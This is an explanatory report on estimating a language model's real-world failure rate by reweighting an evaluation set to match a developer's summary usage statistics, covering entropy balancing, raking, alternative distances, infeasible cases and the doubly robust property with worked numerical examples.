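# Reweighting an evaluation set to match a developer's deployment statistics

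## Why would an evaluator reweight a test set?

Reweighting an evaluation set is a way to estimate how an AI model performs in real use when the tester has only test results and a few summary figures about that use. The tester gives some test items more weight than others so that the weighted set matches those figures, then uses the weighted average score as the estimate. Survey statisticians have adjusted samples this way since the 1940s, and medical researchers have more recently used the method to check disease-risk models against patient records they cannot open. An outside evaluator of a language model is in much the same position, because they can run the model on thousands of prompts but only the developer has access to users' conversations.

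The *evaluation set* is the collection of prompts or cases on which the evaluator has scored the model one by one. The *deployment population* is every input the model receives in real use. The *deployment score* is the model's average score or failure rate over that population, which the evaluator wants to know. A *feature* is any recorded property of an input, such as its topic, language or length. *Shared statistics* are the averages, proportions or counts of features in the deployment population that the developer discloses.

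### Why the test average differs from what users meet

The plain average over an evaluation set would estimate the deployment score well if the items were a random draw from real use, but they almost never are. Test authors pick items that are hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, or that already exist with answers. Suppose an evaluation set holds 800 coding problems and 200 everyday requests, and the model fails 30% of the coding problems and 5% of the everyday requests. It fails 250 of the 1,000 items, or 25%. If only one real input in five is a coding problem, the failure rate in deployment is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If the two failure rates were swapped, the test average would be too low, at 10% compared with 25% in deployment.

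Safety test prompts differ measurably in content from real user queries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports a comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the users' queries. A measure based on a neural network gave 0.19 and 0.055. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. It doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from the requests of people who actually intend harm, because no large public collection of those requests exists.

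Some evidence also suggests that the mix of prompts affects scores. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that language models tended to do worse after deployment where users' prompts had moved away from the instruction-tuning data. This support is indirect because the finding is a correlation and concerns tuning data rather than test data.

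Adding more data from the same sources would not correct a skewed test set. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, discuss a 2017 contest to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people scanned had to be smokers with no recent illness such as pneumonia, among other criteria. Holding out part of the data for testing, the usual precaution, leaves the same skew in both parts, so a model could do well on the held-out scans and still mistake some other disease for cancer in a general hospital.

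### Why the evaluator works from summaries

The obvious remedy is to score the model on a random sample of real conversations, but privacy and commercial secrecy make this difficult. People type confidential medical, legal and workplace information into chatbots, and a competitor could learn from the logs who the customers are and what they use the product for. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, describe the same two obstacles in medicine. They observe that summary characteristics of a group of patients are "much easier to share", and the first table of a published study often contains them already.

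Knowing that 20% of chatbot conversations concern coding reveals almost nothing about any one conversation, and some AI developers already publish such figures. Finer figures protect privacy less, because a count of legal questions in a rarely used language might describe only a handful of people. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the figures coarse.

Coarse figures are usually *marginal shares*, which give the share of inputs with a single feature. They do not determine *joint shares*, which give the share with a combination of features. If 20% of inputs concern coding and 30% are in a language other than English, non-English coding requests could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of traffic. National statistics offices have long faced this problem. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, mention the case in which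 one file has counts by age group and another has counts by profession, but counts for each combination of the two are missing.

### The deployment score as a weighted average

In the two-category example, coding problems make up 80% of the evaluation set and 20% of deployment, so each one should count 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 times. Each everyday request should count 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 times. The 240 failures on coding then contribute 60 and the 10 failures on everyday requests contribute 40. The weighted total is 100 failures in 1,000, which gives the correct failure rate of 10%.

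The step is the same for any number of features. Write x for the features of an input, p(x) for the share of the evaluation set with those features, q(x) for their share of the deployment population, and m(x) for the model's expected score on such inputs. Then

deployment score = Σ q(x) m(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) m(x), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

w(x) is the *density ratio*, which measures how much more common an input is in deployment than in the test. The right-hand sum is an average over the evaluation set, with each item weighted by w(x). For n test items with features x₁ to xₙ and scores y₁ to yₙ, the evaluator would estimate it by (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) give the identity in this form in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, to apply a medical study's results to another population. *Aligning Validation with Deployment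 in Spatial Prediction* (2026) contains the same expression for the error of models that predict values across a geographic area.

The formula uses the same m(x) for both settings. This assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs differs between test and deployment but the model's expected score on inputs with given features stays the same. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without fresh labels commonly rely on this assumption.

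Reweighting assumes that the relation between an item's features and its outcome is the same in the test as in deployment. Whether this holds depends on how the test items were selected. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with scans whose appearance depends on both tumor size and the dose of contrast agent. If researchers discard noisy scans, the relation between scan and tumor size stays the same in the remaining scans. If patients who received a low dose are less likely to be included, the relation changes, and weighting by the scans alone cannot restore it. Something similar could happen with prompts. Coding problems in a test may state the whole task in one tidy paragraph, while users bring half-finished code and explain it over several turns. Both would be labeled "coding", but their failure rates could be far apart.

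The formula also divides by p(x), so p(x) cannot be zero where q(x) is positive. Under this *support condition*, every kind of input found in deployment must also occur in the evaluation set. The evaluation set may contain items that no user would ever send, and these receive a weight of zero. But a dataset that contains only men, an example from Dockès and colleagues, cannot be reweighted to represent women. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) warns that estimates may remain biased whether the available data miss a region of the target population entirely or only underrepresent it.

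If the evaluator knew w(x), the rest would be mostly arithmetic. The evaluator can count p(x) directly but can't see q(x). The standard ways of estimating the ratio need individual inputs from both the test set and deployment. One trains a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs and converts its probabilities into ratios. As Sheng and colleagues point out, such methods can't be used when only summaries of the target population are available.

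The summaries also don't determine the ratio, because very different populations can share them. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Entropic Projection Alignment*. One population has half its members at −2 and half at +2, and another has half at −1 and half at +1. Both average zero, but half of the first lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and none of the second does. Similarly, prompts average 500 words if every prompt has 500 words, or if half have 50 and half have 950. A model that does poorly on long inputs would have quite different failure rates on these two sets of prompts.

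Marginal shares leave a similar gap. If non-English coding requests make up 5% of the evaluation set and between 0% and 20% of deployment, their density ratio could be anything from 0 to 4. Many sets of weights therefore reproduce the same shared statistics, and the evaluator needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to choose the weights closest to equal. Amoukou and colleagues argue that the evaluator doesn't need to recover the full ratio, provided the matched statistics capture whatever the model's errors depend on.

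### Where the method comes from

The 1940 United States census asked everyone 34 questions about population and asked a sample of people 16 more (Pew Research Center, 2012). A table that crosses two traits may then come from the sample even though the bureau knows each trait's totals from the full count, and the sampled table will not match those totals exactly. In 1940, W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published a method for adjusting such tables. It scales the rows to their known totals, then the columns to theirs, and repeats until both match. Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits them with first proposing the procedure for this use, though J. Kruithof had applied the same method to telephone traffic in 1937.

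Deville and Särndal turned this into a general method, *survey calibration*. Each respondent starts with a weight set by the sampling design. The statistician then changes the weights as little as possible, under a chosen measure of distance, until the weighted sample matches every known population total. Scaling rows and columns in turn is the special case for one particular distance. Their 1992 article made the method popular, and Wu (2023), in *Calibration Techniques for Model-based Prediction and Doubly Robust Estimation*, notes that the article is often credited with an idea that goes back to Deming and Stephan.

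The analogy with model evaluation is imperfect because the samples are chosen differently. In the classical theory, the statistics office draws its sample at random with known probabilities, so its estimate is sound before calibration, which mostly makes it more precise. The evaluator's test items were not drawn at random from deployment, so the weights alone have to remove all the bias, and they can do so only as far as covariate shift and the support condition hold. Survey practice has moved closer to the evaluator's situation. Skinner observes in *Calibration Weighting And Non-Sampling Errors* that statistics offices often use calibration to correct for nonresponse, which the classical theory does not cover.

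*Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (Hainmueller, 2012) brought the technique into causal research. It considers studies that compare treated and untreated people when the two groups differ in characteristics such as age and income. The method, called entropy balancing, reweights the untreated group so that its averages, and if desired its variances and higher moments, equal those of the treated group. It keeps the weights as close to uniform as possible, measured by relative entropy. Hainmueller says the method draws heavily on the survey literature. Hainmueller and Xu list adjusting a survey sample to known characteristics of a target population among the uses of *ebalance*, their software package for the method.

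Hainmueller's researcher has individual records for both groups and can choose which averages to match. El-Hay and Yanover have no individual records for the target group, so they can match only the statistics that publications or collaborators provide. They use these to estimate how well a prediction model performs on that group. In most of their tests on patient data, the estimate was much closer to the true performance than the unweighted score was. An evaluator using a developer's usage statistics would do the same thing, but would reweight prompts instead of patients.

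### Three kinds of fault in shared statistics

Deville and Särndal assume the population totals are "accurately known", from a census or an administrative file. A developer's usage figures may be less reliable, and how an evaluator should respond depends on the reason.

The developer's figures may be *incomplete*, meaning that they are all correct but too few to determine the deployment score. For example, the developer might give shares for each topic and for each language, but not for each combination of topic and language. The evaluator can then ask for more figures or report the full range of deployment scores consistent with the existing ones.

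A developer's deployment statistics may not use the same categories that the evaluator applied to the test set. Skinner describes a similar problem in the British Labour Force Survey. Matching the survey to the official number of people claiming unemployment benefit could reduce the variance of the unemployment estimate by 35%. But respondents underreported their claims, so the adjustment had to give too much weight to those who did report them in order to reach the official total. The resulting estimate of unemployment could be 12% too high. The official count need not have been wrong, because the error came from the difference between how the survey and the official count recorded claims. The same kind of error could occur if a developer's automatic labeler classifies a question about spreadsheet formulas as coding while the evaluator classifies it as office work.

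Finally, the developer may *choose figures that favor its model*. A census office ordinarily has no stake in what a survey finds, but a developer has a stake in its model's score. It could publish only true figures but leave out those that would raise the estimated failure rate, or it could publish false ones. In the two-category example, a developer that reported a coding share of 10% when the true share was 20% would lower the estimated failure rate from 10% to 7.5%, and the evaluator couldn't detect the error from its own test results.

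## How are the weights computed?

When the shared statistics describe several features separately, the evaluator has to solve a small optimization problem, because simple division no longer gives the weights. The solution is the set of weights that matches the statistics while staying as close to equal as possible.

### The running example

Suppose an evaluator has scored a language model on 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, the evaluator recorded whether the model used tools, such as web search, and whether the prompt was part of a long conversation. Each of the four combinations has 250 prompts.

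| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Tools only | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Long conversation only | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Both features | 250 | 50 | 20% |

The model fails 75 prompts, so its unweighted failure rate is 7.5%. The developer reports that 30% of real inputs involve tools and 20% belong to long conversations. Both shares are 50% in the evaluation set, so it has too many of the kinds of prompts that the model fails more often. The developer doesn't report how many inputs have both features.

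### The optimization problem

Write fᵢ for the features of item i that the shared statistics describe. In the example, fᵢ is a pair of zeros and ones. Write t for the shared statistics, here (0.3, 0.2), and n for the number of items. The weight wᵢ is the item's share of the total weight. Its *relative weight*, n wᵢ, is 1 for an item that counts as much as it would in a plain average, and it takes the place of the unknown density ratio. The evaluator minimizes

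Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)

subject to three conditions:

wᵢ ≥ 0 for every item, Σ wᵢ = 1, and Σ wᵢ fᵢ = t.

The evaluator minimizes the relative entropy between the chosen weights and equal weights. This relative entropy is zero when every weight is 1/n and reaches its maximum, log n, when one item has all the weight. The last condition makes the weighted set reproduce the shared statistics. Features can be numbers as well as yes-or-no labels. For example, if the developer gives the mean and variance of prompt length, the evaluator includes length and squared length as two features.

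One reason to keep the weights close to equal is that an average that depends heavily on a few items is noisy. The other is an assumption that El-Hay and Yanover call proximity. It holds that the target population (here, deployment) resembles whichever population matching the shared statistics is closest to the available sample. They acknowledge that nobody can fully test this assumption, and suggest that it becomes more plausible as the shared statistics become more detailed.

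An evaluator may want to start from unequal weights. For example, if the evaluation set contains ten near-copies of one prompt, each copy could start with a tenth of the usual weight. To allow this, Hainmueller replaces 1/n with a base weight qᵢ, which makes the sum Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/qᵢ).

### Solving it with Lagrange multipliers

The standard way to minimize something under equality conditions is to attach a multiplier to each condition and set the derivative of the combined expression to zero. Let λ be the list of multipliers for the shared statistics, one for each, and let μ be the multiplier for the condition that the weights sum to one. The combined expression is

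L = Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) − λ·(Σ wᵢ fᵢ − t) − μ(Σ wᵢ − 1).

The dot means that each multiplier is multiplied by its own feature and the products are added. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives

log(n wᵢ) + 1 − λ·fᵢ − μ = 0, and so n wᵢ = exp(μ − 1) × exp(λ·fᵢ).

The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every item, and the weights must sum to one, so

wᵢ = exp(λ·fᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λ·fₖ).

Each weight is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the item's features. Exponentials are positive, so the condition wᵢ ≥ 0 always holds. The formula doesn't use the scores, so an evaluator can compute the weights before running the model and reuse them for several models or kinds of failure.

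In the running example, the multiplier for tools is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.847, and the multiplier for long conversations is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.386. The formulas are this simple because each feature appears in exactly half the evaluation set and the two are unrelated there. Involving tools multiplies a prompt's weight by 3/7, and belonging to a long conversation multiplies it by 1/4. After scaling, the relative weights are 2.24 for prompts with neither feature, 0.96 for tools only, 0.56 for long conversations only and 0.24 for both.

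The four kinds of prompt then make up 56%, 24%, 14% and 6% of the weighted set. Tools account for 24% + 6% = 30% and long conversations for 14% + 6% = 20%, as the developer reported. The reweighted estimate is

0.56 × 2% + 0.24 × 4% + 0.14 × 4% + 0.06 × 20% = 3.84%,

about half the plain average. The 6% for prompts with both features is 30% × 20%, the share they would have if the features were unrelated in deployment too. The developer hasn't said that they are.

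### The dual problem and the algorithm

In larger problems the multipliers have no simple formula, and the evaluator has to search for them. The search uses the *dual problem*, a companion to the original problem in which the unknowns are the multipliers instead of the weights. Here it is to minimize

D(λ) = log[(1/n) Σ exp(λ·fᵢ)] − λ·t.

The slope of D with respect to any one multiplier is the weighted average of that feature minus the developer's figure for it. At the minimum all the slopes are zero, so all the statistics match. D is also convex (bowl-shaped), so a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. Minimizing D involves far fewer unknowns than solving for the weights directly, with two multipliers instead of 1,000 weights in the example, and there are no side conditions to enforce. El-Hay and Yanover expect the dual to be more numerically stable for this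 reason. Medical researchers do the same computation when they reweight one trial's patients to match another trial's published averages, and *On matching-adjusted indirect comparison and calibration estimation* (2021) recommends the dual as more efficient.

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Label every test item with the features that the developer's statistics describe, one column for each statistic. Leave out redundant columns, such as the share of short conversations when the share of long ones is already there.
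2. Set every multiplier to zero, which makes the weights equal.
3. Compute the weights from the exponential formula, then the weighted average of each column.
4. Subtract the developer's figures from these averages. If every gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance, go to step 6.
5. Multiply the gaps by the inverse of the features' weighted covariance matrix, subtract the result from the multipliers, and return to step 3. If the change overshoots, shorten it.
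6. Multiply each item's score by its weight and add up the results.

Step 5 is Newton's method, which uses the curvature of D as well as its slope. In the example, the first update moves the multipliers from zero to −0.8 and −1.2. This brings the weighted shares to 31.0% for tools and 23.1% for long conversations, close to the targets of 30% and 20%. After the third update, both shares match their targets to two decimal places.

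Hainmueller's software uses a similar scheme and usually finishes within seconds on moderately large datasets. In *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020) matched a deliberately skewed sample of 10,000 records from a US health survey to 357 statistics of the full survey. Their own program took about 21 seconds, while a general-purpose solver took 19 minutes. They say computing time is typically proportional to the number of items and to the square of the number of statistics. It is therefore unlikely to limit an evaluator who has a few dozen usage figures.

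### Raking

Deming and Stephan's procedure of scaling rows and columns in turn, now usually called *raking*, produces the entropy balancing weights without explicit optimization. In the running example, prompts with tools are 50% of the set and should be 30%, so the evaluator first multiplies their weights by 0.6 and the weights of the other prompts by 1.4. The evaluator then adjusts for conversation length, multiplying the weights by 0.4 for long conversations and 1.6 for short ones. A prompt with a short conversation and no tools ends up with a weight of 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24, and one with a long conversation and tools ends up with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

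One pass is enough here only because the two features are unrelated in the evaluation set. Suppose the set instead held 400 prompts with neither feature, 400 with both, and 100 with each feature alone. Scaling for tools would bring the share of prompts involving tools to 30%, but scaling for conversation length would then lower it to about 20%, because most of the long conversations also involve tools. The evaluator would have to alternate between the two adjustments until both shares stopped changing.

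This works because each scaling multiplies the weights of all items with a given feature by a common factor, which changes that feature's multiplier. The new value makes the feature's share match its target, so it minimizes D with the other multipliers held fixed. Barratt and colleagues prove this equivalence for features that sort items into categories. But raking is slower than Newton's method. For tables with two known margins, Deville and Särndal report that raking may need 15 to 20 rounds, while Newton's method typically needs 3 to 5, and that raking takes three to four times as long overall.

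*balance* (2023) describes a Python package for weighting survey data. The package adjusts the weights in rounds and stops when it reaches a set number of rounds, when the largest remaining difference between any weighted share and its target is small enough, or when the weights barely change from one round to the next. An evaluator should check which rule applied, because weights from a run that stopped at the round limit may not match the developer's statistics.

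Scaling by one feature at a time also preserves the association between features. In the set with 400, 100, 100 and 400 prompts, the odds that a prompt involves tools are 16 times as high in long conversations as in short ones. Raking multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 16. With the same two figures from the developer, prompts with both features then make up 15.6% of the weighted set instead of 6%, and the same failure rates give an estimate of 5.2% instead of 3.84%. Any joint pattern that the developer doesn't report comes from the evaluation set, where it may only reflect how the prompts were collected. For a similar reason, *balance* advises against relying on raking weights for estimates about a subgroup when a method that uses joint shares is available.

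### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. Suppose the scores vary independently and all have the same variance σ². The weighted average Σ wᵢ yᵢ then has variance σ² Σ wᵢ², while a plain average of m items has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = 1 / Σ wᵢ².

This m is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision. It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single item has all the weight.

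In the example, the squares of the relative weights add up to 250 × (2.24² + 0.96² + 0.56² + 0.24²) = 1,577.6. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,577.6, or about 634. By this measure, reweighting reduces precision as much as discarding 366 of the 1,000 prompts would.

The effective sample size is only a guide, because it assumes that all scores have the same variance, which is rarely true. Here, failures vary most among prompts with both features, and these prompts receive the least weight. The standard error of the estimate, calculated directly from the four failure rates, therefore falls from 0.80 percentage points before weighting to 0.62 after it. It would rise if the heaviest weights fell on the prompts whose scores vary most. A large effective sample size also doesn't prevent bias. The plain average has the largest possible value, 1,000, even though the evaluator had reason to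 distrust that average.

### Other measures of distance

Relative entropy is only one way to measure how far weights are from equal. Chu, Lu and Yang (2022), in *Targeted Optimal Treatment Regime Learning Using Summary Statistics*, use a family of distances with a single adjustable number, γ:

Σ [(n wᵢ)^(γ+1) − 1] / [γ(γ+1)].

Relative entropy is the limit as γ approaches 0. Setting γ to 1 gives the *chi-squared* distance, and minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing Σ (wᵢ − 1/n)². The limit as γ approaches −1 gives *empirical likelihood*, which maximizes Σ log wᵢ. All three can match the developer's figures exactly, but they produce different values for the joint shares that the developer doesn't report.

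| Distance | Neither | Tools only | Long only | Both | Estimated failure rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 3.00% | 658 |
| Relative entropy | 56% | 24% | 14% | 6% | 3.84% | 634 |
| Empirical likelihood | 58.6% | 21.4% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 4.20% | 611 |

With the chi-squared distance, each relative weight is a linear function of the features, so the evaluator can find all the weights by solving one set of linear equations. INSEE, the French statistics office, calls this the quickest of the four methods in its software. The estimate equals what survey statisticians call the regression estimator. The evaluator can also get it without computing weights, by fitting a linear regression of failure on the two features and taking the prediction at 30% tools and 20% long conversations. In the example, each feature adds 9 percentage points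 to the fitted failure rate, so the prediction is 7.5% − 0.2 × 9% − 0.3 × 9% = 3.0%.

Weights that follow a straight line can be zero or negative, however. In the example, the weight of prompts with both features is exactly zero, so the 50 failures among them have no effect on the estimate. If the developer had reported 20% for tools instead of 30%, the relative weight of these prompts would be −0.2, and every additional failure among them would lower the estimated failure rate. Survey statisticians sometimes accept negative weights, but these make little sense for an evaluator who wants the weighted set to resemble real traffic. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) avoids them by replacing any negative value with zero and solving for the multipliers with that cutoff in place.

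Empirical likelihood rules out both zero and negative weights, because the logarithm of a weight falls without limit as the weight approaches zero. Each relative weight is the reciprocal of a linear function of the features. The method tends to produce very large weights when the match is difficult. Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal's calibration*, find these weights more extreme than the exponential weights, and warn that the search can reach values for which the formula is undefined. They call this method "minimum entropy" and use "raking ratio" for what this report's other sources call entropy balancing, so formulas are a safer guide than names when comparing software.

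The choice of distance can change the estimate even when the test set is large. For surveys, Deville and Särndal prove that, under mild conditions, all the estimators in their family have the same variance in large samples, and they suggest choosing a distance by convenience and by the range of the weights. Their proof assumes a random sample from the target population. As such a sample grows, the gap between its averages and the known totals shrinks, the weights approach their starting values, and the choice of distance makes less difference to the estimate. For a test set, the gap doesn't shrink. With 100,000 prompts in the same proportions as the running example, the three estimates would still be 3.00%, 3.84% and 4.20%.

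Hainmueller prefers relative entropy, as do Sheng and colleagues, because it keeps the weights from going negative and because earlier work in econometrics found it more robust when the underlying model is wrong. These are sensible grounds for a default, but they don't show that 6% is a better guess than 8.6% for the share of prompts with both features. *Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* (Morikawa, Komukai and Hattori, 2025) offers a rule that uses the data to choose among distances. However, the rule assumes that the outside source also reports its average outcome, which for an evaluator would be the deployment score itself. An evaluator can check how much the choice matters by computing the estimate with two or three distances. If the results differ by more than the evaluator can accept, the shared statistics are too coarse for the purpose.

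Evaluators can also limit the weights directly. Deville and Särndal describe distances that keep each weight between a floor and a ceiling, and Barratt and colleagues allow a rule such as "no item counts less than half or more than double". These limits can conflict with the shared statistics. In the running example, the weighted share of prompts with neither feature must equal 50% plus the share with both. Doubling the original 25% of prompts with neither feature brings them only to 50%, so the share with both would have to be zero, but the floor keeps it at 12.5% or more. No set of weights within those limits therefore matches the developer's two figures.

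### When no weights fit

Sometimes no non-negative weights match the shared statistics even without such limits. If the longest test prompt has 2,000 words and the developer reports an average of 3,000, no non-negative weights can reproduce that average, because the result can't exceed the largest value in the set. Chu and colleagues state the general condition that the shared statistics must lie in the *convex hull* of the items' features, the region that averages with non-negative weights can reach. This example contradicts Deville and Särndal's statement that exponential weights always exist. The chi-squared method can often match statistics outside the region, but only by using negative weights.

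In the dual problem, multipliers that keep growing and gaps that never close are a sign of trouble. Reported shares of exactly zero can have the same effect, but harmlessly. If the developer reports no long conversations, their correct weight is zero, which the exponential formula can only approach. The evaluator can remove the long conversations and start again.

When the failure is real, it may have any of three causes:

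- **A kind of input is missing from the test.** The developer reports that 5% of inputs are in Korean, and the evaluation set has no Korean prompts. The support condition is broken.
- **The statistics contradict one another.** Rounding may make the topic shares add up to 101%, or the developer may have taken two figures from different months.
- **There are too many statistics for the number of items.** El-Hay and Yanover expect this to be common when the sample is small compared with the number of conditions.

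Rounding calls for a little slack. Barratt and colleagues let the user give a range for each statistic, such as 29.5% to 30.5% for tools, instead of a single value. Another option is to replace the exact match with a penalty for missing it. El-Hay and Yanover minimize

‖Σ wᵢ fᵢ − t‖ + c × D(w),

where the first term is the size of the mismatch, D(w) is the distance from equal weights, and c sets the balance between them. They use one-millionth for c, so the weights match as closely as they can and stay near equal only as a secondary aim. A larger c tolerates more mismatch in exchange for steadier weights. *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions* (2016) reaches a similar compromise by penalizing large multipliers in the dual. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* loosens the conditions gradually until a solution appears, where a comparable R function would simply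 fail.

Relaxing the match is risky because the program always returns an estimate, even when the evaluation set lacks some kinds of deployment inputs. Suppose the evaluation set in the running example contained no long conversations. The relaxed method would match the 30% share of tools, miss the 20% share of long conversations, and estimate a failure rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%, which describes only short conversations. An evaluator who relaxes the match should therefore publish the remaining gap for every statistic next to the estimate. If a gap is large because inputs are missing, the evaluator should write more test prompts, since changing the penalty can't reveal the model's failure rate on inputs it never received.

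Having very few prompts of some type can be almost as serious as having none. If 5 of the 1,000 prompts were long conversations and the developer reported 20%, an exact match would exist, but each of the 5 would count 40 times. The effective sample size would be about 116, and those five prompts would carry a fifth of the total weight. Hainmueller suggests trimming very large weights to reduce the variance, and checking whether the results depend on those weights.

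An exact match also doesn't prove that the support condition holds. Suppose the evaluation set had prompts with neither feature, with tools only, and with long conversations only, but none with both. Weighting these groups at 50%, 30% and 20% would reproduce the developer's figures and give an estimate of 3.0%. That estimate would leave out the 20% failure rate on prompts with both features, however common those prompts were in deployment.

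## When does the reweighted estimate equal the deployment score?

Matching the developer's figures doesn't by itself make the estimate right. Covariate shift and the support condition must hold too, and even then the shared statistics leave the joint shares open. In large samples the estimate is right if at least one of these also holds:

- The *score is linear*: the model's expected score is a constant plus a fixed amount per unit of each shared feature.
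- The *shift is log-linear*: the logarithm of the density ratio is a constant plus a fixed amount per unit of each shared feature.

An estimator is *doubly robust* when it needs only one of two models to be correct. Zhao and Percival (2015) proved in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* that entropy balancing has this property. They studied Hainmueller's problem, where untreated people correspond to the evaluation set and treated people to the deployment population. Hainmueller had not stated conditions under which the method gives the right answer. The result surprised Zhao and Percival because the method doesn't explicitly model either the outcome or who gets treated. Sheng and colleagues restate the property for researchers who have only summaries of the target population.

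### The proof

Let f(x) be the shared features of an input with features x, and let v(x) be the relative weight that entropy balancing gives such an input when the evaluation set is very large. The reweighted estimate then approaches Σ p(x) v(x) m(x), while the deployment score is Σ q(x) m(x). The weighted set and the deployment population agree on the total and on the shared statistics:

Σ p(x) v(x) = Σ q(x) = 1 and Σ p(x) v(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) f(x) = t.

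If the score is linear, then m(x) = a + b·f(x) for some a and b, so the estimate and the deployment score both equal a + b·t. This half of the proof doesn't use the exponential formula, so it holds for any weights that match the statistics.

If the shift is log-linear, the density ratio q(x)/p(x) is the exponential of a linear function of f(x). The entropy balancing weights have the same form, and both satisfy the equations above. Once the evaluator has removed redundant features, the dual objective D has a single minimum, so only one function of this form can satisfy those equations. So v(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the estimate equals the deployment score no matter how the scores depend on the features.

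The same equations give the error when neither condition holds. Subtracting a linear function from m(x) changes both sums by the same amount, so for any a and b

estimate − deployment score = Σ [p(x) v(x) − q(x)] × [m(x) − a − b·f(x)].

The left bracket is the gap between the weighted shares and the true shares, and the right bracket is the gap between the score and a straight line. Their product is small if either gap is small, so an evaluator can tolerate a condition that holds only approximately.

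Zhao and Percival also prove the linear case, and their proof shows that an evaluator who uses entropy balancing gains nothing by adding a linear regression on the same features. A doubly robust estimator usually fits a regression to the outcomes and uses it to correct the weighted average. When that regression is linear in the features used for entropy balancing, the correction is exactly zero, because the weighted features already equal their targets. A regression with interactions could help, but applying it to deployment requires the joint shares that the developer has withheld.

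### Both conditions in the running example

Let j be the share of deployment inputs with both features. The developer's two figures then fix the other shares: 30% − j for tools only, 20% − j for long conversations only, and 50% + j for neither. Multiplying these by the four failure rates gives

deployment failure rate = 3% + 14% × j.

The 14% measures how far the scores are from linear. Tools alone add 2 percentage points to the failure rate, and so do long conversations alone. A linear pattern would therefore put the failure rate for prompts with both at 6%, but the actual rate is 20%.

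If prompts with both features failed at 6%, the coefficient of j would be zero, and the deployment failure rate would be 3.0% regardless of the joint shares. All three distance measures would also give 3.0%.

With the actual 20%, the 3.84% estimate is exact if j is 6%, as it is when tool use and long conversations are unrelated in deployment. If j is 10%, the true rate is 4.4%, so the estimate is 0.56 points too low.

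Log-linearity is a relation between the evaluation set and deployment, so the same deployment can satisfy it for one evaluation set and not for another. For two yes-or-no features, it requires the association between them to be equally strong in the evaluation set and in deployment. The running example's evaluation set has no association, so the condition holds only if deployment has none either. In the set with 400, 100, 100 and 400 prompts, the odds of tool use are 16 times as high in long conversations as in short ones, so the estimate of 5.2% is right only if the same is true in deployment. Evaluators who suspect that users' long conversations involve more tool use can therefore improve their estimate by collecting prompts with a similar association.

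The condition depends on the distance used. Morikawa and colleagues point out that choosing a distance amounts to choosing a model for the density ratio. With the chi-squared distance, the ratio must be linear in the features, and with empirical likelihood, its reciprocal must be linear. In the running example, the chi-squared estimate is right if j is 0%, and the empirical likelihood estimate is right if j is 8.6%.

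An evaluator can check whether the score is linear, because they have a score for every test item. Here the 14-point departure from linearity has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The check gets harder with more features, since 30 features form 435 pairs and some combinations will have few prompts or none. Failure rates also often multiply instead of adding. If tools and long conversations each doubled the failure rate from 2% to 4%, prompts with both would fail at 8% instead of 6%. With j at 10%, the resulting error would be less than 0.1 points.

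It is much harder to check whether the shift is log-linear. In the running example, every value of j from 0% to 20% fits the developer's figures equally well.

### A more flexible model of the shift

In entropy balancing, the statistics the developer reports determine the model of the shift. Sheng and colleagues instead let the evaluator choose a formula for the density ratio with some unknown parameters, and the formula may include combinations of features that the developer doesn't report. If the developer reports K statistics, the parameters must satisfy K + 1 equations, one for each statistic and one that makes the weights average to one. The formula can therefore have at most K + 1 parameters.

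An evaluator can use an extra statistic to infer a joint share. Suppose the developer in the running example also reports that 24% of inputs concern coding. In the evaluation set, coding makes up 60% of the prompts with both features and 20% of each of the other kinds. The evaluator assumes that the density ratio depends on tools, conversation length and their combination, but not separately on coding. The proportion of coding within each kind of prompt is then the same in deployment, so the overall coding share is 20% + 40% × j. Setting this equal to 24% gives a j of 10% and an estimated failure rate of 4.4%.

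That formula has four parameters and there are only four equations, so no equation is left to test the assumption about coding. If the developer also reported the share of requests in Spanish, and Spanish was unevenly spread across the four kinds of prompt, we could use that figure to calculate j a second way. If the two values disagreed, the formula would be wrong.

Sheng and colleagues propose a specification test based on this principle. It measures how far the fitted formula is from satisfying all the equations at once, relative to the sampling error. If the formula is correct, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with degrees of freedom equal to K + 1 minus the number of parameters. A small p-value is evidence against the formula.

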